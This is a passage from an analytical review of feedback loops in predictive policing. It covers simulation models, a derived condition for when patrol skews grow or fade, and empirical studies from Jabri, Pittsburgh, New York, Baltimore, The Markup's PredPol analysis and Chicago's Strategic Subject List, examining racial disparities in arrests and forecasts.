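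A fixed number of patrols could produce the same result without any such theory. If 1,600 crimes fall at random on 1,600 cells, the average is one per cell, but about 30 cells will have four or more. A department that must place 20 patrols each day will send them to 20 of those cells. If the officers discover extra offences there, the next day's list will favour the same cells. A plain count of past crimes would behave in much the same way. The urn model has no aftershocks either, yet if crime rates are equal and each area starts with one ball, it can end at any split. In FRA's grid simulations, too, the number of inflated cells matched the number that police were told to treat as hot spots.

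Two further runs would help to separate the explanations. One would rank the cells by a simple count instead of the self-exciting model. The other would spread patrols evenly on days when no cell stood out by more than chance. If hot spots still formed with the simple count, the self-exciting model would not be needed to produce them, though it could still make them form faster. The cause matters for the remedy, because a department that bought a different algorithm but kept its daily list of 20 places might see no improvement.

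### When patrols prevent crime

The models so far hold crime constant, whatever the police do. *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (Hao, Mily and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that patrols prevent burglaries and that police records are accurate but late.

In their model, burglars wander between houses and drift towards attractive targets. Each burglary makes a house more attractive for a while, as well as the houses around it. Police presence lowers the chance that a burglar will strike, and officers drift towards places where their data show the most burglary. If *S* is the current rate of burglary at a place and *H* is the rate that appears in the police data, then

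$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \frac{S-H}{\tau}$$

where τ is the delay. With a short delay, *H* follows *S* closely. With a long one, officers respond to burglaries that happened some time ago.

The feedback here tends to correct itself. Burglary rises in a neighbourhood, officers arrive, burglary falls and they move on. When the police's information was only slightly delayed, the hot spots disappeared and crime settled at an even level across the city. With a moderate delay, officers reached a hot spot after it had begun to shift and stayed after it had gone, so crime rose and fell in cycles while the hot spots moved, split and merged. With a longer delay, the hot spots moved erratically. With a practically infinite delay, the police learned nothing new and the hot spots stayed where they were.

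In one version, the cycles began when the delay reached about 2.48 time units, where one unit is how long a burgled house remains a more attractive target. If that were 15 days, the threshold would be about five weeks. The threshold changes with the number of police and with how far the effect of a burglary spreads to neighbouring houses, so the figure is not a guideline for a real department.

Hao and colleagues also compared three ways of deploying the same number of police after hot spots had formed. Officers with perfect, instant information brought the average burglary rate down to 0.92 in the model's units. The rate was 1.03 with delayed information and about 1.2 with patrols fixed at the original hot spots. Updating patrols from late data worked better than never updating them, even though it kept the hot spots moving.

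Cycles can have causes other than a delay. In *Global Bifurcations and Pattern Formation in Target-Offender-Guardian Crime Models*, Yerlanov, Wang and Rodríguez (2025) studied a related model with a fixed number of police. They found that an even spread of crime breaks up into either lasting hot spots or recurring waves once the police response to attractive targets passes certain thresholds. They note that earlier work found the same equations so sensitive to starting conditions that their value for prediction is doubtful.

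Hao and colleagues map burglaries in Chicago for the last two quarters of 2025 as evidence that real hot spots move. The hot spots shifted between the quarters while police staffing hardly changed. Two quarters are too few to tell whether the shift was part of a cycle, a seasonal change or chance, and the researchers offer the maps only as motivation for their model.

Neither burglary model can produce the loop that critics describe, because patrols in these models can only reduce the number of records. The urn model has the opposite limitation, since its patrols can only add records. If police both discover and deter the same offence, the result depends on which effect is stronger.

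### What decides the outcome

A rough condition combines the two effects. It is a simplification of the models above rather than a result from any of them. Take two areas that differ only in how many patrols they have at the start, and suppose that each forecast uses only the last round's records. A small skew in patrols is then multiplied each round by

$$g = k\,(d + r - c)$$

- *d* is the share of an area's records that patrols discover.
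- *r* is the percentage by which extra reporting raises the records when patrols increase by 1%.
- *c* is the percentage by which deterrence lowers the records when patrols increase by 1%.
- *k* is the percentage by which the department increases patrols when an area's records rise by 1%.

| Value of *g* | Effect on the initial skew |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | It grows |
| Exactly 1 | It persists |
| Between 0 and 1 | It fades |
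| Between −1 and 0 | It switches between the areas and fades |
| Below −1 | It switches between the areas and grows |

For drug possession, *d* is close to 1. If nobody is deterred and patrols follow the records in proportion, so that *k* is 1, *g* is also 1 and the skew persists. A small change in *g* would alter this outcome. For example, if a 1% increase in patrols deterred 0.1% of offences, *g* would be 0.9 and the skew would halve in about seven rounds.

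Even when the unfair part of the skew fades, the forecast can make a real difference between areas look many times larger than it is. With the same *g* of 0.9, if one area really had 10% more offences than the other, patrols would settle at about 2.6 to one, with 72% of them in the busier area.

In the earlier burglary example, with 41 reports in each area, *d* is only about 0.06, so the skew nearly disappeared in one round. If deterrence is stronger than discovery, *g* is negative, and the police begin to chase burglary from one area to the other, much as in Hao and colleagues' model.

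The deployment rule can reverse these results. If every patrol goes to the top-ranked area, *k* is in effect very large, and the loop could run away even for burglary. Random variation makes this somewhat less likely, because a monthly count of 41 reports normally varies by six or seven, so a different area would often rank first. In Plainfield, by contrast, *k* was about zero because officers hardly ever followed the forecasts.

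Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) proved a more general result in *Performative Prediction*, a paper about models whose predictions change the data they go on to learn from. Repeated retraining settles on a single answer if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Their condition is

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. The quantity β measures how strongly the training process reacts to such a shift, and γ how sharply the fit worsens as the model moves away from its best answer. When the data respond more strongly than this, retraining may never settle. A winner-take-all ranking falls outside the guarantee, since a tiny change in the forecast can move every patrol.

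Even when the condition holds, the model may settle on a wrong answer. Perdomo and colleagues call a model stable if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces. A 60/40 forecast for two equal areas is stable in this sense, because 60% of the records come from the first area. A department therefore can't rule out a feedback loop by showing that its forecasts match its records or have stopped changing.

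To predict the outcome, a department would need to record whether a resident reported each incident or a patrol found it, and how many hours officers spent in each place. It would also need to know how closely its officers follow the forecasts and how long the software keeps old records, both of which it can look up. The effects of patrols on reporting and offending are harder to measure because police normally send more officers where they already expect more crime. Isolating those effects requires patrols to vary for reasons unrelated to crime, such as random assignment. Experiments of this kind have at least measured deterrence.

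## Whether more policing raises or lowers recorded offences

A feedback loop can sustain itself only if extra patrols produce extra records, meaning that $d + r - c$ is positive in the condition $g = k(d + r - c)$. Researchers can measure the combined effect of discovery, reporting and deterrence from the change in recorded offences when patrols increase, without estimating the three terms separately. To measure that change fairly, they need to compare places with similar forecasts but different amounts of patrol.

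### A change in one department's forecasts

In *Algorithmic Policing*, the economist Ranae Jabri (2023) found such a comparison in a US jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. On each shift, the software picked the 24 boxes with the highest predicted risk in each district, and the department told officers to patrol them between calls.

Until November 2019, the day-shift forecasts used assaults, robberies, vehicle thefts, car break-ins and calls about gunfire. On 20 November the department added residential and commercial burglary, which changed the list of boxes. The new list replaced the old one on officers' maps with no visible sign of the change, and the official in charge told Jabri that the timing was random. The software kept computing the old list, so Jabri could compare old-list boxes from before the change, when officers received them, with those from afterwards,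 when officers did not.

Some boxes appeared on both lists, so officers still received them after the change. The regression allows for this:

$$Y_{it} = \beta A_{it} + \delta L_{it} + \xi N_{it} + \text{(past crime)} + \mu_i + \phi_{dt} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $Y_{it}$ is the number of incidents in box *i* on shift *t*. $L_{it}$ is 1 if the box was on the old list, $A_{it}$ is 1 if officers were also receiving that list, and $N_{it}$ is 1 if officers received the box on the new list. The terms $\mu_i$ and $\phi_{dt}$ account for lasting differences between boxes and daily changes in each district. β is the effect of flagging a box to officers. The jurisdiction did not track its patrol cars, so Jabri could not measure the effect of the patrols themselves.

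| Type of incident | Average in old-list boxes | Change when officers received the box | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious property and violent crime | 9.3 | −2.9 | −5.8 to −0.01 |
| Traffic incidents | 1.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 to +1.6 |
| Shots-fired calls | 0.5 | +0.6 | +0.1 to +1.1 |

*Incidents per 1,000 boxes per day shift. The intervals follow from the published standard errors.*

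Serious crime fell by about 30%, with an interval from almost no effect to a fall of 60%. The fall was larger (4.8 per 1,000) when Jabri included the eight surrounding boxes, so there was no sign that crime had moved into them. The evidence for an increase in traffic incidents is only suggestive. Both results are in the expected direction, since burglary and robbery records come mostly from victims and traffic records mostly from officers.

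The estimates are based on few events. Jabri publishes averages instead of counts, but the averages convert to whole numbers if the jurisdiction has six districts. In that case, the old-list boxes had 385 serious crimes, 69 traffic incidents and only 20 shots-fired calls in just over nine months. Jabri takes the increase in shots-fired calls as confirmation that officers went to the boxes. Twenty calls are weak evidence of this, especially since officers in Plainfield almost never followed their forecasts.

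The timing is also a problem because officers had the old list from May to November but not from November to March. The regression removes seasonal changes that affect every box in a district by the same amount, but the busiest boxes probably have the largest swings. If crime rose by 10% everywhere over the winter, it would rise by about 0.9 per 1,000 in the old-list boxes and by less than 0.2 in the average box. Much of that difference could appear in the regression as deterrence from May to November.

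As a check, Jabri compared boxes just above PredPol's cut-off with boxes just below it and found a larger fall, of 5.0 per 1,000 (standard error 1.3), or 64% of the average. This is weaker support than it seems, because PredPol's risk scores were unavailable and a neural network estimated them. The method drops the 8% or so of boxes that the network put on the wrong side of the cut-off, which are probably the ones nearest to it and so the ones it should compare. It is also hard to believe that patrols fitted in between calls caused a 64% fall.

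Jabri describes the results as evidence of feedback that could amplify existing inequities. For serious crime, however, the estimated feedback works against amplification, because sending officers to a box lowers the number of serious crimes recorded there. Shots-fired calls, which also went into the forecasts, rose, but serious crime fell by about five times as much, so on balance a box that officers were sent to should have received a lower rating later. Traffic incidents did not go into the forecasts in this jurisdiction, but they would matter more in a town like Piscataway, which used PredPol to forecast them.

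### Why the racial gap in arrests widened

Jabri also estimated the effect on arrests for aggravated assault and robbery, separately by race.

| Group | Expected arrests if officers had not received the box | Estimated change (standard error) | Change in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.41 | −0.34 (0.17) | −82% |
| Black | 0.99 | −0.08 (0.31) | −8% |
| Hispanic | 0.10 | +0.02 (0.13) | +19% |

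*Arrests per 1,000 boxes per day shift.*

The gap widened because arrests of white people fell steeply while arrests of Black people hardly changed. The Black share of these arrests rose from 71% to 92%, but there is no evidence that more Black people were arrested for violent crime inside the boxes. The difference between the two groups' percentage changes is only marginally significant (p = 0.085), though it is clearer when the surrounding boxes are included (p = 0.019).

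If patrols had deterred everyone equally and officers had treated suspects alike, arrests of both groups should have fallen by about the same percentage. Jabri considers the result consistent with officers enforcing the law more heavily against Black people inside the boxes. On this view, patrols prevented some offences by Black people, but officers became more likely to arrest those who did offend, and the two effects cancelled out. Alternatively, the patrols may have deterred mainly white offenders. Without a measure of offending by race, the data cannot separate these explanations.

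Chance is a third possibility. With six districts, the published rates would mean that police arrested two white people where the model predicted 11, and 24 Black people where it predicted 26. These numbers are so small that a few arrests could change the result.

For traffic incidents, arrests of Black people appear to have risen, though the increase is significant only at the 10% level, and the Black–white difference is just significant at the 5% level (p = 0.047). For property crime, arrests of both groups appear to have fallen, with no clear difference between them. Brantingham and colleagues found no significant change in the ethnic mix of arrests in Los Angeles, but they compared two kinds of hot spot, whereas Jabri compared boxes that officers received with boxes that they didn't.

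### More officers across a whole city

Studies of police hiring have larger samples. *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* (Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues, 2022) used records from 242 large US cities between 1981 and 2018. A simple comparison would mislead, because cities may hire officers in response to crime and because official counts of officers contain errors. One analysis therefore corrected the errors with a second, separately collected count of officers. Another used federal hiring grants, which gave some cities extra officers for reasons that probably had little to do with local crime.

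| Yearly change per additional officer | Using a second count | Using federal grants |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level arrests, such as drug possession and disorderly conduct | +7.1 | +22.0 |
| Recorded serious crimes | −17.8 | −23.5 |
| Arrests for serious crimes | −1.0 | −1.6 |
| Homicides | −0.06 | −0.10 |

The standard errors are small compared with these estimates. Serious crimes and arrests for them both fell, which suggests that the additional officers reduced serious crime mainly by deterring people rather than by locking up offenders. But arrests rose for the minor offences that officers mostly find for themselves.

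The racial effects also differed by type of offence. Arrests for drug possession and liquor violations rose 2.5 to 3 times as much per head among Black residents as among white residents, but the difference for low-level arrests as a whole was not statistically significant. FBI data count most Hispanic arrestees as white, so the true gap between Black and non-Hispanic white residents may be larger. Arrests for serious crimes fell four to six times as much per head among Black residents as among white residents. This result, which rests on far more arrests than Jabri's, is the opposite of Jabri's finding for violent crime.

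More officers therefore increased the racial disparity in arrests for drugs and alcohol and reduced it in arrests for serious crime. But city totals cannot show a feedback loop. If a city hires officers and drug arrests rise by 10% in every neighbourhood, the ranking of neighbourhoods does not change, and neither does a forecast based on that ranking.

### Pittsburgh's patrols

A trial in Pittsburgh came closer to the situation that matters for a feedback loop, in which police patrol only some forecast locations. In *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill forecast homicide, rape, robbery and aggravated assault, excluding domestic incidents. Every week for a year, officers received 36 hot spots, each 500 feet across. Half were "chronic" hot spots, which had the most violence over the previous 12 months, and half were "temporary" ones,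 where a neural network predicted that violence would rise above its usual level.

The researchers split each of the city's six police zones into two halves and alternated between them weekly, starting with a randomly chosen half. They computed hot spots in the inactive half too, but withheld these from the police to use as a comparison. Officers visited the assigned hot spots between other duties and spent an average of 35 minutes a day in each. Under department policy, they were to talk with residents and avoid aggressive enforcement of minor offences.

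The treated hot spots had 24 fewer serious violent crimes than the comparison hot spots, a reduction of 25.3%. These figures imply about 71 crimes against 95, a gap that chance alone would produce roughly 6% of the time. Fitzpatrick and colleagues report stronger statistical evidence (p < 0.001) from a regression on the number of patrols in each hot spot. Officers partly chose how often to visit, so the number of patrols was not random, but the researchers found no sign that officers favoured places with more or less violence. Only foot patrols had a significant effect. Crime in neighbouring cells fell slightly, if it changed at all.

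Treated hot spots received about 13 proactive patrols a week, and comparison hot spots received about two. If a nearly sevenfold increase in patrols lowers recorded offences by 25%, each 1% increase lowers them by about 0.15%. A department that assigned patrols in proportion to these recorded offences would have a *g* of about −0.15, so an initial skew would almost disappear in one round.

During more than 24,000 patrols and the half-hour after each, police made four arrests. Two were for minor drug offences that officers saw themselves, and two followed emergency calls about domestic disturbances. An officer walking through a high-crime block could presumably have found many more minor offences. The number of offences a patrol discovers therefore depends heavily on its instructions, as well as on the type of offence. The arrest count excludes stops, searches and citations, so it can't rule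 out other kinds of intrusive policing.

Fitzpatrick and colleagues chose serious violence as the target partly to avoid the feedback loop that drug arrests can create.

### Visible patrols and displaced crime

Police visibility seems to matter for deterrence. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) tested marked cars, unmarked cars, a briefing about the forecast areas and ordinary policing, with 20 police districts randomly assigned among them. Property crime in the forecast areas was 31% lower than expected with marked cars, and there was no meaningful reduction with the other methods. The areas were so small and had so few crimes that even the 31% is uncertain. Officers in unmarked cars can still discover offences, so unmarked patrols may add records without preventing much crime.

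Other trials found less deterrence than Pittsburgh's. CEBCP's *Evidence-Based Policing Matrix*, a database of policing research, includes a trial in which 20 areas received foot patrols and violent crime did not fall significantly. *Pushing Crime Around the Corner* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2017) studied 1,919 high-crime streets in Bogotá, some of which the city randomly chose for eight months of doubled policing, better municipal services or both. Security improved on the chosen streets, but the intensive policing appeared to push property crime to nearby ones. If that happens, a forecast will start to send patrols to the nearby streets. The original skew may fade, but police will keep moving patrols as crime moves.

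### Operation Impact in New York

Under Operation Impact, which began in 2003, the New York police department sent about two-thirds of its new academy graduates to high-crime "impact zones" and encouraged them to stop people and enforce laws against minor offences. *The Effects of Local Police Surges on Crime and Arrests* (MacDonald, Fagan and Geller, 2016) compared small areas inside the zones with areas outside them in the same precinct and month, from 2004 to 2012.

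| Type of offence | Recorded offences | Arrests |
|---|---|---|
| All | −12% | +53% |
| Burglary | −46% | +47% |
| Robbery | −15% | No clear change |
| Assault | −12% | No clear change |
| Misdemeanours | −18% | +35% |
| Weapons | +37% | +32% |
| Drugs | −3% | −8% |

*Estimated difference associated with an area being an impact zone.*

Recorded weapons offences rose because officers searched more people and found more weapons, mostly knives. For burglary and for total offences, the direction of the feedback loop depends on which records a model uses. A forecast trained on reported burglaries would have lowered the zones' ratings, while one trained on burglary arrests would have raised them. The dispute between PredPol's founders and their critics over whether to use arrests in a forecast is therefore about the direction of the loop as well as the accuracy of the data.

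The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. The main model has no term for lasting differences between areas, so part of the 46% gap may come from zones that always had less burglary than their neighbours. When MacDonald and colleagues added such a term, the effects became much smaller and the fall in total crime was no longer significant. Robbery, assault and burglary still fell, while weapons offences and total arrests still rose. The researchers prefer their original model because areas in the same precinct tended to become zones together. The version with the extra term is more convincing for judging a feedback loop.

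They also examined whether the stops themselves reduced crime. Stops based on signs of an actual offence, such as an apparent drug deal, were associated with about three fewer crimes for every 100 stops. Stops based on vaguer grounds, such as "furtive movements", were 50% more common and had no consistent association with less crime. This suggests that most of the deterrence came from the visible presence of officers, and that many stops increased contact with the police but did little to reduce crime. If so, a department could keep much of the deterrence while creating far fewer records, as Pittsburgh apparently did.

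The distinction still matters in New York. The city ended Operation Impact in 2015, but according to Vital City, a similar strategy that began in May 2023 has since covered 12 square miles, twice the earlier programme's average.

### Drug offences

The effect of extra policing is least clear for drug possession, the subject of the critics' best-known evidence. In New York's impact zones, recorded drug offences and drug arrests both fell slightly despite the rise in stops. But in a 2009 trial of foot patrols in Philadelphia, drug detections rose 15%, according to Temple University's *PFPE research summary*. Pedestrian stops rose 64% and arrests 13%, while violent crime fell 23% compared with similar areas. Chalfin and colleagues also found more drug arrests in cities that hired more officers.

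Targeted crackdowns, by contrast, have lowered recorded offences. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, a review of policing trials, reports a 58% reduction in crime at a targeted drug location in Jersey City and a significant fall in drug incidents after Philadelphia posted officers on drug corners. Dealers may leave a corner or move indoors when an officer stands there all day, whereas an officer who passes through and searches pedestrians is more likely to find drugs.

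Even the Philadelphia increase was smaller than a persistent loop requires. In the example of areas A and B, each extra shift discovered one more offence, so records rose in proportion to patrols. In Philadelphia, each 1% increase in pedestrian stops came with about 0.3% more drug detections. If stops are a fair measure of police effort and the department assigns patrols in proportion to these records, *g* is about 0.3, and an initial skew shrinks by roughly 70% each round. Stops are a crude measure of effort, since these officers were on foot and probably stopped more people per hour than a car patrol would. A winner-take-all deployment rule could still produce a runaway loop.

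### The likely direction for each type of offence

In the table below, a loop "corrects" a skew if extra patrols reduce the next forecast and "reinforces" it if they raise the forecast. Reinforcement makes the skew persist or grow only if the patrols' effect on the forecast is large enough or the deployment rule exaggerates it.

| Type of offence | Who usually discovers it | Measured effect of extra police on records | Likely direction of the loop |
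|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary and vehicle theft | Victims | Serious crime down about 30% in Jabri's jurisdiction; burglary down in New York | Corrects |
| Robbery and serious assault | Victims and witnesses | Serious violence down 25% in Pittsburgh; robbery and assault down in New York | Corrects |
| Weapons possession | Officers | Up 37% in New York | Reinforces |
| Disorder and liquor offences | Mostly officers | 7 to 22 more low-level arrests a year per extra officer, including drug arrests | Probably reinforces |
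| Traffic offences | Officers | Up 0.8 per 1,000 boxes, possibly by chance | Probably reinforces |
| Gunfire | Residents and officers | Shots-fired calls up 0.6 per 1,000 boxes, on very few calls | Doubtful |
| Drug possession | Officers | Down 3% in New York, up 15% in Philadelphia | Doubtful |

Studies of traffic offences mainly need more data. If the effect is as large as Jabri's estimate, about two and a half times as many observations would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Collecting them would take around two years in the same jurisdiction. A better design would withhold a random half of the boxes each week, which would also remove the problem with the seasons.

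For gunfire, researchers could use rooftop microphones, as Ang and colleagues did, and compare detected gunshots with calls, both in the boxes officers received and in those they did not. If calls rose while detected gunshots stayed the same, the patrols would be changing what gets reported.

For drug possession, a trial would have to vary what officers do as well as where they go. Some hot spots could get visible patrols with instructions like Pittsburgh's, others could get patrols that stop and search people, and the rest could get no extra patrols. Logging officers' time in each place is practical. Ariel, Bland and Sutherland (2017) measured patrol time at English railway stations by giving every security guard a hand-held tracker (*‘Lowering the threshold of effective deterrence’*). Drug records from such a trial would show whether each kind of patrol raises or lowers recorded possession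 offences. To learn whether drug use itself had changed, researchers would also have to survey residents in all three groups of hot spots.

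## Whether software is worse than the policing it replaces

A forecast can be wrong about crime and still improve on earlier police practice. Lum and Isaac compared PredPol's forecasts for Oakland with survey estimates of drug use and found a large racial skew. PredPol's founders compared its hot spots in Los Angeles with those chosen by human analysts and found that the ethnic mix of arrests was similar. Both findings could be right, because the first study compared the software with an estimate of actual crime and the second compared it with existing practice.

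Suppose two areas have equal crime. A commander sends 70% of patrols to area A out of habit, and a new program sends 60%. The program over-polices A by ten percentage points compared with an even split, which is half the commander's excess. Now suppose a feedback loop raises the program's share by one point a month while the commander's stays at 70%. The program still does better on average over the first year, at 65.5%, but in the twelfth month it reaches 71% and does worse than the commander. Whether the program is worse therefore depends on the baseline and on how long the comparison runs. The commander's share may change as well, since people also learn from the records their patrols produce.

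### Three methods in a simulated Baltimore

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, by Samin Semsar and colleagues, tested three methods on police records from Baltimore. One was PredPol's published algorithm. The other two represented ordinary hot spot policing and used kernel density estimation, which spreads each past crime smoothly over the surrounding area of a map and adds up the results. One of these two used only the past month's records, while the other used a year or more, as PredPol did.

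The researchers tested each method in eight settings, with either 40 or 400 officers, either all recorded crime or only aggravated assaults, and residents who reported either 40% of crimes or none. Each simulation started on 1 January 2019 and lasted 300 days, and they ran it 20 times. On the first day, every method had the full police records for the previous year. After that, it learned only of crimes that residents reported or officers detected. If *k* officers were in a neighbourhood, they detected each crime there with probability

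$$1-(1-0.5)^k$$

so one officer would detect half of the neighbourhood's crimes and two would detect 75%.

PredPol did best on average. It detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings and was usually the fairest method too. The table shows the number of settings, out of eight, in which PredPol had the lowest average unfairness, and the number in which unfairness grew over the 300 days.

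| Measure of unfairness | PredPol lowest on average | Grew with PredPol | Grew with one-month map | Grew with one-year map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven police numbers across neighbourhoods | 6 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Uneven police numbers relative to crime | 6 | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Black–White gap in police numbers | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Black–White gap relative to crime | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

PredPol's lead also shrank. On the last day, the one-year map detected the most crime in six of the eight settings. One day's ranking depends partly on where that day's crimes happened to occur, but the pattern matches the commander example, in which the program does better on average even as its lead shrinks.

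Semsar and colleagues write in their abstract that predictive policing "amplified bias faster" than hot spot policing. Their detailed results support this for the spread of police across neighbourhoods and for the Black–White gap relative to crime. PredPol gives recent crimes extra weight, so it effectively has a shorter memory than the one-year map, and the urn model suggests that a shorter memory speeds up the loop. But the Black–White gap in police numbers changed fastest under the one-month map in five of the eight settings.

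That doesn't make the one-month map the worst amplifier of racial bias, because the ranking by speed doesn't account for whether the gap widened or narrowed. With this map, the gap widened in only two of the five settings and narrowed in the other three. The researchers suspect that the narrowing gaps would eventually have reopened in the opposite direction, since police were moving towards the group that had started with fewer police. But that movement occurs whenever a gap narrows, so it isn't evidence that the gap would reverse. Only a longer simulation could show whether it would.

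Patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when PredPol used only aggravated assaults. When it used all recorded crime, they drifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings, and eight of the ten neighbourhoods it most often over-policed were White. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. Downtown, which is mostly White, usually received the largest share of patrols. Many people on downtown streets live elsewhere, so extra patrols in a White neighbourhood need not mean extra stops of White residents.

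### What the Baltimore comparison leaves out

Under the detection formula, spreading officers out increases the number of crimes detected. If two neighbourhoods each have ten crimes, two officers will detect 7.5 on average if they work in the same neighbourhood and ten if they work in different ones. Semsar and colleagues found that the methods that spread police most evenly also detected the most crime, especially with 400 officers. At least part of that link follows from the formula, and PredPol's advantage in accuracy may too.

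A 50% chance of detection is also far too high for burglary, which officers rarely witness. This high rate makes the records depend more on patrols, which strengthens the feedback loop. The simulation assumes that every neighbourhood reports 40% of its crime, so it leaves out differences in reporting, and it doesn't model deterrence. The researchers acknowledge both omissions.

The Baltimore simulation also treats the police database as a complete record of crime. "Over-policed" therefore means that a neighbourhood received more police than its share of recorded crime justified. If Baltimore's officers had recorded a larger share of offences in Black neighbourhoods than in White ones, the simulation would count the extra records as extra crime and the extra patrols as fair. The drift towards White neighbourhoods is therefore hard to interpret as evidence about racial justice, although it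 does show that the loop need not run in the direction that Lum and Isaac found in Oakland.

The simulation compares PredPol with simpler software and leaves out the judgement of analysts and commanders. It is good evidence that a department can't avoid feedback by going back to density maps, but weaker evidence about how PredPol compares with patrols assigned by sergeants.

### PredPol's forecasts in 38 places

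The Markup analysed forecasts that police departments had received, which its partner Gizmodo had found in unprotected cloud storage through links on a Los Angeles police web page. The journalists kept 38 US agencies with at least six months of forecasts and matched each prediction to a census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. They then compared the residents of the most-targeted 5% of block groups with the population of the jurisdiction.

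| Group | Places where its share was higher in the most-targeted areas |
|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 of 38 |
| Latino residents | 21 of 38 |
| Asian residents | 13 of 38 |
| White residents | 8 of 38 |
| Households earning under $45,000 | 27 of 38 |
| Households earning over $200,000 | 8 of 38 |

The Markup emphasised that Black or Latino residents were over-represented in 32 of the 38 places. If that counts places where either group was over-represented, it is weak evidence, because if each group had an even and independent chance of being over-represented, at least one would be in about three-quarters of places. The figure for White residents is more convincing. They were over-represented in eight places, when about 19 would be expected if race made no difference, and a count that low would very rarely occur by chance. Across whole jurisdictions, the link between predictions and race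 was fairly weak, with a median rank correlation of 0.16 for Black residents and −0.26 for White residents.

Block groups are much larger than PredPol's boxes, so they can hide differences between streets. Using older census data, the journalists examined 46 majority-White block groups whose population had changed little. In 36 of them, the predictions fell mostly on blocks with higher shares of Black or Latino residents. Block groups also caused errors in places such as Farmers Branch, Texas, where many predictions for shopping-centre car parks were counted towards the mostly White residents nearby.

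PredPol's chief executive, MacDonald, called the data "erroneous". He said that Jacksonville, Texas, had accidentally doubled some shifts and so received extra predictions, and that the files for at least 20 departments included test reports the company produced after those departments stopped using the software. The Markup had already removed predictions from outside the dates when each department used PredPol, but it kept Jacksonville's extra predictions because the department did receive them. Neither problem seems likely to explain a pattern across 38 places.

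MacDonald's more important reply was that residents of areas with more boxes reported crime at a higher rate. The Markup couldn't tell whether this reflected more crime or more willingness to call the police, because it had no measure of crime that didn't come from the police. Its baseline was the resident population, which shows who would experience the extra patrols but not whether the patrols were justified.

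The investigation also compared the forecasts with existing policing. In all 11 departments that supplied detailed arrest data, the most-targeted areas already had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole. In Salisbury, Maryland, the rate was almost seven times as high. The journalists concluded that the algorithm at best reproduced how officers had been policing and at worst would reinforce it. Their data support the first claim better than the second, because they added up each area's predictions over the whole period, which showed that the output was skewed but not whether the skew grew. The files covered up to three years, so comparing early and late forecasts in each place would have been a useful first check, although real changes in crime could also have changed the forecasts.

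At one public housing complex in Jacksonville, PredPol predicted 3,276 assaults in 614 days. Police made 31 arrests there in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence and most of the others for outstanding warrants or drug possession. The forecasts of violence could have led to drug arrests by bringing officers to the complex, but the department released no record of its patrols, so it is unknown whether officers were there because of the forecasts.

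The exception is Plainfield, New Jersey, where patrol logs show that officers almost never followed the forecasts. The software therefore can't have created a feedback loop there, and any skew in its forecasts came from records that residents and ordinary policing had already produced.

### Chicago's list of high-risk people

Chicago is the one place where researchers could compare people an algorithm had singled out with similar people it had not. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the first version of the Strategic Subject List, which named 426 people in March 2013. The algorithm counted how often someone had been arrested with a person who later became a homicide victim, or with an associate of that person. Police officials then changed the list by hand, and some high-scoring people they left off served as a comparison group.

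The researchers started with 17,754 people who had at least one such link to a homicide victim. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, race, arrests, previous police contact and risk score. The weighted group was equivalent to about 273 people. Its average risk score was 209, still lower than the average of 269 for people on the list, so the researchers also adjusted for the score in the analysis.

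| Outcome in the following year | Estimated odds for people on the list, relative to the comparison group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| At least one contact card from a police stop | 1.48 | 0.007 |
| Any arrest | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | 0.01 |
| Being shot | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Being murdered | 1.04 | 0.96 |

The R Street Institute summarized the results as showing that people on the list were more likely to be arrested, but this is firmly established only for shooting arrests. The overall difference in arrests could be due to chance, and even the result for shootings depends on nine people from the list and five from the comparison group.

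Saunders and colleagues found no sign that the extra police contact had led to the shooting arrests. Chicago police explained the arrests differently, saying that detectives consulted the list for suspects after a shooting. At least one of the nine arrests fits this account, because the shooting happened before the list existed. Used this way, the list may have helped solve cases, but it would also have directed suspicion towards people the department already knew.

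Officers followed this list only slightly more than Plainfield's officers followed PredPol. Nobody mentioned the list in more than two-thirds of the 48 management presentations that the researchers observed. Commanders had received little guidance and mostly told officers to visit the people named or to approach them if they saw them. Contact cards may have increased partly because officers filled in more cards for the same number of encounters. That would matter almost as much for a feedback loop as extra stops, because either would increase the activity recorded in the data for a model that used the cards.

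The first version did not use them, and an arrest could raise someone's score only through the other people arrested at the same time. The evaluation covered one version of the list for one year and did not recalculate anyone's score, so it doesn't show the last step of the loop either.

The racial comparison again depends on the baseline. About 77% of the people on the list were Black, which is far above the Black share of Chicago's population but about the same as the share among the 17,754 people with arrest links to a homicide victim (77.5%). The first version chose from this pool, so it added no racial skew. Whether the pool was already skewed depends on whom the police had arrested in earlier years.

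### Officers who learn from their own records

Even where police don't use forecasting software, the people they arrest can be unrepresentative of those they might have arrested. In *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, Gonçalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025) used differences in how readily officers in Chicago and Seattle make arrests to estimate the racial mix of everyone at risk of arrest. Black people made up 56% of those arrested but only about 49% of those at risk. This implies that, among people at risk of arrest, a Black person was about a third more likely to be arrested than someone who wasn't Black.

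The human version of the loop begins when officers use such records to decide whom to watch. *A Behavioural Theory of Discrimination in Policing* (Hübert and Little, 2023) describes an officer who divides his time between two equally large groups, A and B. If he spends a share $w_A$ of his time on group A, he catches $p_A w_A$ crimes there, where $p_A$ is the group's true crime rate. To learn the rate, he has to divide his catches by his time. Selection neglect, the error that also drives Harcourt's ratchet, is the failure to make some or all of this correction.

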